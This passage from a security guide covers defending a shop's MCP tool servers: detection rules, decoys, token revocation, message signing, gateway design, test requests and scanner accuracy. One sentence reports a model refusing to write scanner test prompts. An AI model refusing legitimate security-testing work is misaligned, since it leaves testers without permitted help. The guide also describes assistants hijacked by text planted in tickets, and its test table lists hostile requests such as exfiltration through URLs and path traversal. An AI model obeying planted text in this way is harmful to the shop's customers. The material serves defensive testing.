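Errico and colleagues suggest using logs to learn which tools each role normally uses, in what order, at what times and with how much data. *ChainWatch* (2026) proposes a more detailed version that converts each call into 20 numbers describing, for example, the type of action, the call rate and whether the call carries data from an earlier result or crosses to another server. It then looks for suspicious progressions in the sequence of calls.

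*TraceAegis* (2025) uses only each tool's inputs and outputs and the order of the calls, all of which a gateway can record. A method that also needed the assistant's conversation would be hard to use, because the server never receives it.

False alarms are the main practical difficulty. The shop's 60 employees generate about 12,000 tool calls a day. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 percent of those calls would raise 120 false alarms a day, and staff would soon ignore it. If the detector instead assessed each employee's activity once a day, the same error rate would produce a false alarm about every other day.

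Simple rules based on the shop's own records are likely to work better. A lookup is suspicious if the customer has no open ticket or the employee isn't on shift, even if it is the only one that day. These rules could catch the patient thief, who makes only a normal number of lookups.

The shop could also plant decoy records of invented customers that no genuine ticket would mention. If 200 of the 200,000 records were decoys, a thief picking records at random would have an even chance of opening one within about 700 lookups. At 40 a shift, that would take 17 or 18 shifts, so decoys can limit a slow theft but won't catch it early.

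### Revoking access and recovering

The number of records that one user's stolen access can expose, *E*, is roughly

*E* = *r* × (*d* + *s*)

where *r* is the number of records the limit allows per hour, *d* is the hours until someone notices the theft and *s* is the hours it then takes to stop it. At 60 an hour, a theft that takes two hours to notice and one to stop exposes 180 records. At 10 a second, it exposes 108,000.

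Slow detection can undo the benefit of a limit. The intrusion at Services Australia went unnoticed for 83 days. At 60 lookups an hour, a thief could copy 119,520 of the shop's records in that time. The daily limit of 80 would reduce this to 6,640.

The NSA points out that MCP doesn't specify how to revoke tokens, so the shop has to arrange this itself. When it suspects that a thief is using `staff-17`'s token, it can respond as follows:

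1. Block `staff-17` in the staff list that the server checks on every call.
2. Revoke the user's refresh tokens at the authorization server.
3. Delete the user's state handles and cancel any pending approvals.
4. Find out how the thief got the token before the employee signs in again. A compromised laptop would leak the new token too.
5. Use the log to list every record, refund and file the account touched.

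If the cause was a hijacked assistant, the shop must also remove the planted text from the ticket, because the assistant could read it again after a fresh sign-in.

Microsoft's draft gives the gateway its own sessions, which last one hour by default, and lets an operator revoke one session or all of an agent's sessions. An agent can have ten sessions at once, so revoking only the one that triggered the alert could leave nine active.

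Recovery depends on the kind of harm. The shop can restore an overwritten report from a backup, and it can cancel a refund that the payment system hasn't sent. Holding refunds for a day would let the shop cancel more of them, but honest customers would wait longer for their money. The shop can't retrieve copied records, so after a theft it would mainly use the log to identify which customers to warn.

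### What signed messages add

MCP relies on encryption to protect messages in transit. This doesn't protect a request inside a gateway, which has to decrypt the request to read it. The NSA therefore proposes adding a cryptographic signature to the message, along with an expiry time and data that prevents replay.

Microsoft's draft describes one way to do this. The sender and receiver share a secret key, and the sender computes

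*signature* = HMAC(*key*, *payload* ‖ *nonce* ‖ *timestamp* ‖ *sender*)

Here HMAC is a standard function whose output nobody can produce without the key, ‖ joins pieces of text, and the nonce is a value used only once. The receiver rejects a message that is more than five minutes old or has a nonce it has already seen. It then recomputes the signature and compares it with the one it received.

If someone changed the mug refund from £18.50 to £185, the signatures would no longer match. If they sent the original message again, the receiver would recognise the nonce. A thief who had only the access token couldn't sign a new request, provided the client kept the signing key somewhere safer than the token.

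Signatures don't stop malicious requests when the signer is compromised or dishonest. A compromised client holds the key and can sign any request. When an assistant is hijacked, its client works normally and signs whatever requests the model generates. A dishonest employee's requests also carry valid signatures.

Signing doesn't prevent every duplicate payment. If the server's reply gets lost, an honest client may create a new message with a new nonce for the same refund, so the server still has to check the order's remaining balance.

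If the client and server share a key, the server can create the same signatures as the client. A signed refund request therefore wouldn't settle a dispute in which the employee accused the shop of inventing it. A public-key signature would be better evidence because the server could check it but not forge it, though it would prove only that the employee's software sent the request.

### Checks in each server or in a gateway

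The shop can put its checks in each tool server, in a gateway or in both. The word *gateway* covers several kinds of product. *GatewayBench* (2026) studies seven gateways that combine several servers and shape the set of tools the model sees. It excludes others that mainly manage infrastructure or translate between protocols. A product called a gateway may therefore have few of the controls in this comparison.

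| Question | Checks in each server | Checks in a gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Each developer may write different rules or forget one | One set of rules and one log format cover every server |
| Bypass | Difficult, because the checks run with the tool | Easy if a server also accepts direct connections |
| Failure | One server stops | Every server behind it stops, or loses its protection |
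| Knowledge of the task | Knows the order, the ticket and earlier refunds, but sees only its own calls | Sees calls to all servers, but doesn't know what the customer paid |

A gateway can more easily detect that an assistant read a customer's record from the support server and then sent an email through another server. Checks for whether someone has already refunded an order, such as A-1042, work better on the support server. Neither has access to the conversation. *MCP-DPT* describes a tool called MCIP-Guardian that evaluates each call using the whole interaction, including who is sending what information about whom. To use MCIP-Guardian, the shop would have to give it more context than the support server has.

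Microsoft's draft checks a tool call in this order:

1. Refuse the call if the tool is on the deny list.
2. Refuse it if there is an allow list and the tool isn't on it.
3. Ask for approval if the tool is marked as sensitive, and refuse the call if nobody approves it.
4. Refuse it if the agent has exceeded its rate limit.
5. Otherwise, forward it to the tool server.

An empty allow list permits every tool, so an administrator who removes the last name to block everything would instead allow every tool. The approval step comes before the rate limit, so a hijacked agent that has used up its calls could still flood an employee with approval requests. Checking the limit near the end also conflicts with the draft's statement elsewhere that every intercepted call uses up part of the agent's allowance. The lists use tool names without server names, so if the shop's warehouse server had its own `search_orders`,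 one entry would allow both tools.

The draft requires the gateway to refuse calls when a component fails. That is the safe choice for refunds, but a broken gateway would then cut off all 60 assistants from every tool server. The shop can reduce this risk by running two copies of the gateway with shared rate counts.

Extra protection also slows down calls, though probably not enough to matter in a support conversation. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) measured a different kind of protection, which runs isolated copies of a server for each call. This isolation increased the typical time for a database tool from about 2 milliseconds to about 40, and for fetching a web page from 18 to 110.

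The NSA advises caution with security proxies that understand MCP, because they are still immature. The shop should use a gateway to apply shared rules, log calls and spot patterns across servers, and keep the checks on orders, amounts and state handles in the support server. The support server should accept connections only from the gateway and still check tokens itself, in case a request gets around the gateway.

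### Testing the server without a model

Asking an assistant to misbehave mostly tests the assistant, and if the model refuses, the tester learns nothing about how the server would handle a thief's requests. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a guide from a company that makes web security tools, treats an MCP server as a web API that accepts requests from any client able to send them. The shop should therefore write its own test requests and send them directly to the server.

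The tests need a copy of the support server with invented customers, a simulated payment system and accounts for two employees and a trainee. The tester starts with a valid request that should succeed, because a switched-off server would appear to pass most of the other tests. The table is based on the limits and ticket rules described so far.

| Test | Request | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| No token | Call each tool without a token, under every authentication setting | 401, and no tool runs |
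| Wrong audience | Send a valid token issued for the shop's email server | 401 |
| Missing scope | Call `issue_refund` with only `orders:read` | 403, naming `refunds:write` |
| Hidden tool | Call `issue_refund` as a trainee whose tool list omits it, with a token that has the scope | 403, and no refund |
| Another user's object | Refund an order that isn't on the employee's open ticket | 403, and no refund |
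| Another user's handle | Send `staff-17`'s report handle as `staff-23` | The same "not found" reply as for an invented handle |
| Invalid arguments | Try an amount above the price paid, an undefined argument and a file name that leads to a dummy file outside the reports folder | An error that states the rule but reveals no folder names, and no change to money or files |
| Excess volume | Look up 61 permitted test records within an hour, using two tokens for the same employee | 60 succeed, the next is refused, and an alert appears |
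| Harmful sequence: copying data out | Read a test customer's record, then put the phone number in a web address for `fetch_attachment` | The lookup succeeds, but the server contacts no outside address |
| Harmful sequence: false refunds | Request valid refunds for intact goods on successive open tickets | Refunds succeed up to £600, then the server asks for a colleague's approval |

The last test deliberately lets some harm through to check whether the loss stops at the figure in the threat model and whether the log contains enough to reconstruct it. The tester should repeat all the tests through the gateway and then try to reach the server directly. The direct attempt should fail.

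*Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report on Tencent's security scanner, recommends judging a server by its response rather than by the hostile request the tester sent. A reply that only repeats a suspicious argument doesn't prove a flaw. The shop can go further on its own test copy by checking the database, disk, payment simulator and network log after each call, because a server might return an error after doing the damage.

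People who test other organisations' servers have fewer options. *Exposed by Design* left out denial-of-service tests because it examined live systems. It inferred that one server had contacted an internal address partly from a reply that took 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3.

The same study shows why the test with no token is worth running. It found that 380 of 414 servers (91.8 percent) lacked OAuth, although some of these used other credentials, such as fixed keys. In one of its scans, 106 of 464 servers let anyone call tools without a credential.

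Software can automate some of these tests. PortSwigger's *MCP Server Scanner* finds a server's tools and checks for missing authentication, hidden methods and faulty token validation. The shop still has to write tests for its own ticket and refund rules.

### How well scanners perform

*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested three scanners on 130 vulnerable servers and 130 servers in which two experts had found no exploitable flaws of the relevant kinds. These kinds included command injection, path traversal, database injection and requests to addresses chosen by the caller. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* evaluated a tool that looks for authorisation checks in source code.

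| Scanner | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| MCPSafetyScanner | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Cisco's MCP scanner | 26.9% | 24.6% |
| VIPER-MCP | 92.3% | 0% |
| Authorisation detector, Python servers | 92.3% | 4.2% |
| Authorisation detector, JavaScript and TypeScript servers | 90.1% | 4.8% |

MCPSafetyScanner flagged clean servers more often than vulnerable ones, and Cisco's scanner did little better than chance. If Cisco's scanner performed the same way on a company's 100 tool servers, 10 of them vulnerable, it would raise about 25 alarms, of which about three would be correct. Of the servers it passed, 9.7 percent would be vulnerable, compared with 10 percent of all 100.

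The comparison may be unfair to both products, because they also look for other problems. According to Sun and colleagues, Cisco's scanner assesses tools partly by their descriptions, while these flaws are in the code.

VIPER-MCP's result also needs some caution because its developers built the test. Of the 130 vulnerable servers, 63 came from public records of earlier flaws. The number of remaining servers, 67, equals the number of newly found flaws for which the developers had received public identifiers. If those servers contain the same flaws, the tool was almost certain to detect them, and its 10 misses would all be among the other 63. The miss rate for that group would be 16 percent, compared with 7.7 percent overall. VIPER-MCP also doesn't check for database injection, the most common flaw in TrendAI's sample.

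Smaller studies show other gaps. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tested its tool on nine vulnerable servers, two written in Python and seven in JavaScript. Reading the source code revealed problems only in the Python servers, but observing the servers as they ran revealed problems in all nine. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) checked 41 servers that its scanner had flagged and found four false alarms. About 90 percent of the alarms were correct, but checking only flagged servers doesn't show how many vulnerable ones the scanner missed.

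Many scanners use a language model, and their results can change with the model. With GPT-5.4, VIPER-MCP detected 120 of the 130 vulnerable servers. With smaller models, the best combination detected 88, and combinations that used Claude Haiku 4.5 for the analysis detected at most two because it refused to write the test prompts. Yang and colleagues found a similar effect when they scanned agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. With the same instructions, the false alarm rate ranged from 1.2 to 18.7 percent depending on the model.

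Comparable figures for gateways are harder to find. *MCP-DPT* credits the proxy MCP-Guard with high detection accuracy, but accuracy measured on one set of attacks would not apply to a shop with different tools and rules. The shop should measure its gateway with its own tests and a week of ordinary calls, counting the harmful calls that get through and the legitimate calls it blocks.

### When to redo the threat model

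After a routine software update, the shop can usually just repeat the tests. It should go back to the list of callers, tools and harms when any of these changes:

- **Tools:** A new tool, a new argument or a tool that returns more data can create new attacks, including combinations with older tools.
- **Connections:** Another server in the same assistant may give a hijacked agent a way to send data out.
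- **People:** Customers or contractors who gain access may be more likely to misuse it than employees.
- **Limits:** A higher refund limit or a broader scope changes the exposure of every token.
- **Model or approval settings:** These affect how easily an attacker can hijack the assistant, and so the ranking of threats that only the model or an approval prompt stops.
- **Protocol revision:** A new version can remove something the defences relied on, as when MCP removed sessions.
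- **Incidents:** An attack that the list didn't include shows that the list needs more than one extra row.

Software can help detect some of these changes. Microsoft's draft compares a server's current tools with a saved list and ranks the differences. It treats a removed tool as critical and an added one as only a warning, which makes sense for someone whose software might break. A server owner worried about hostile callers should reverse that order, because a removed tool can no longer do harm and nobody has yet assessed the new one.
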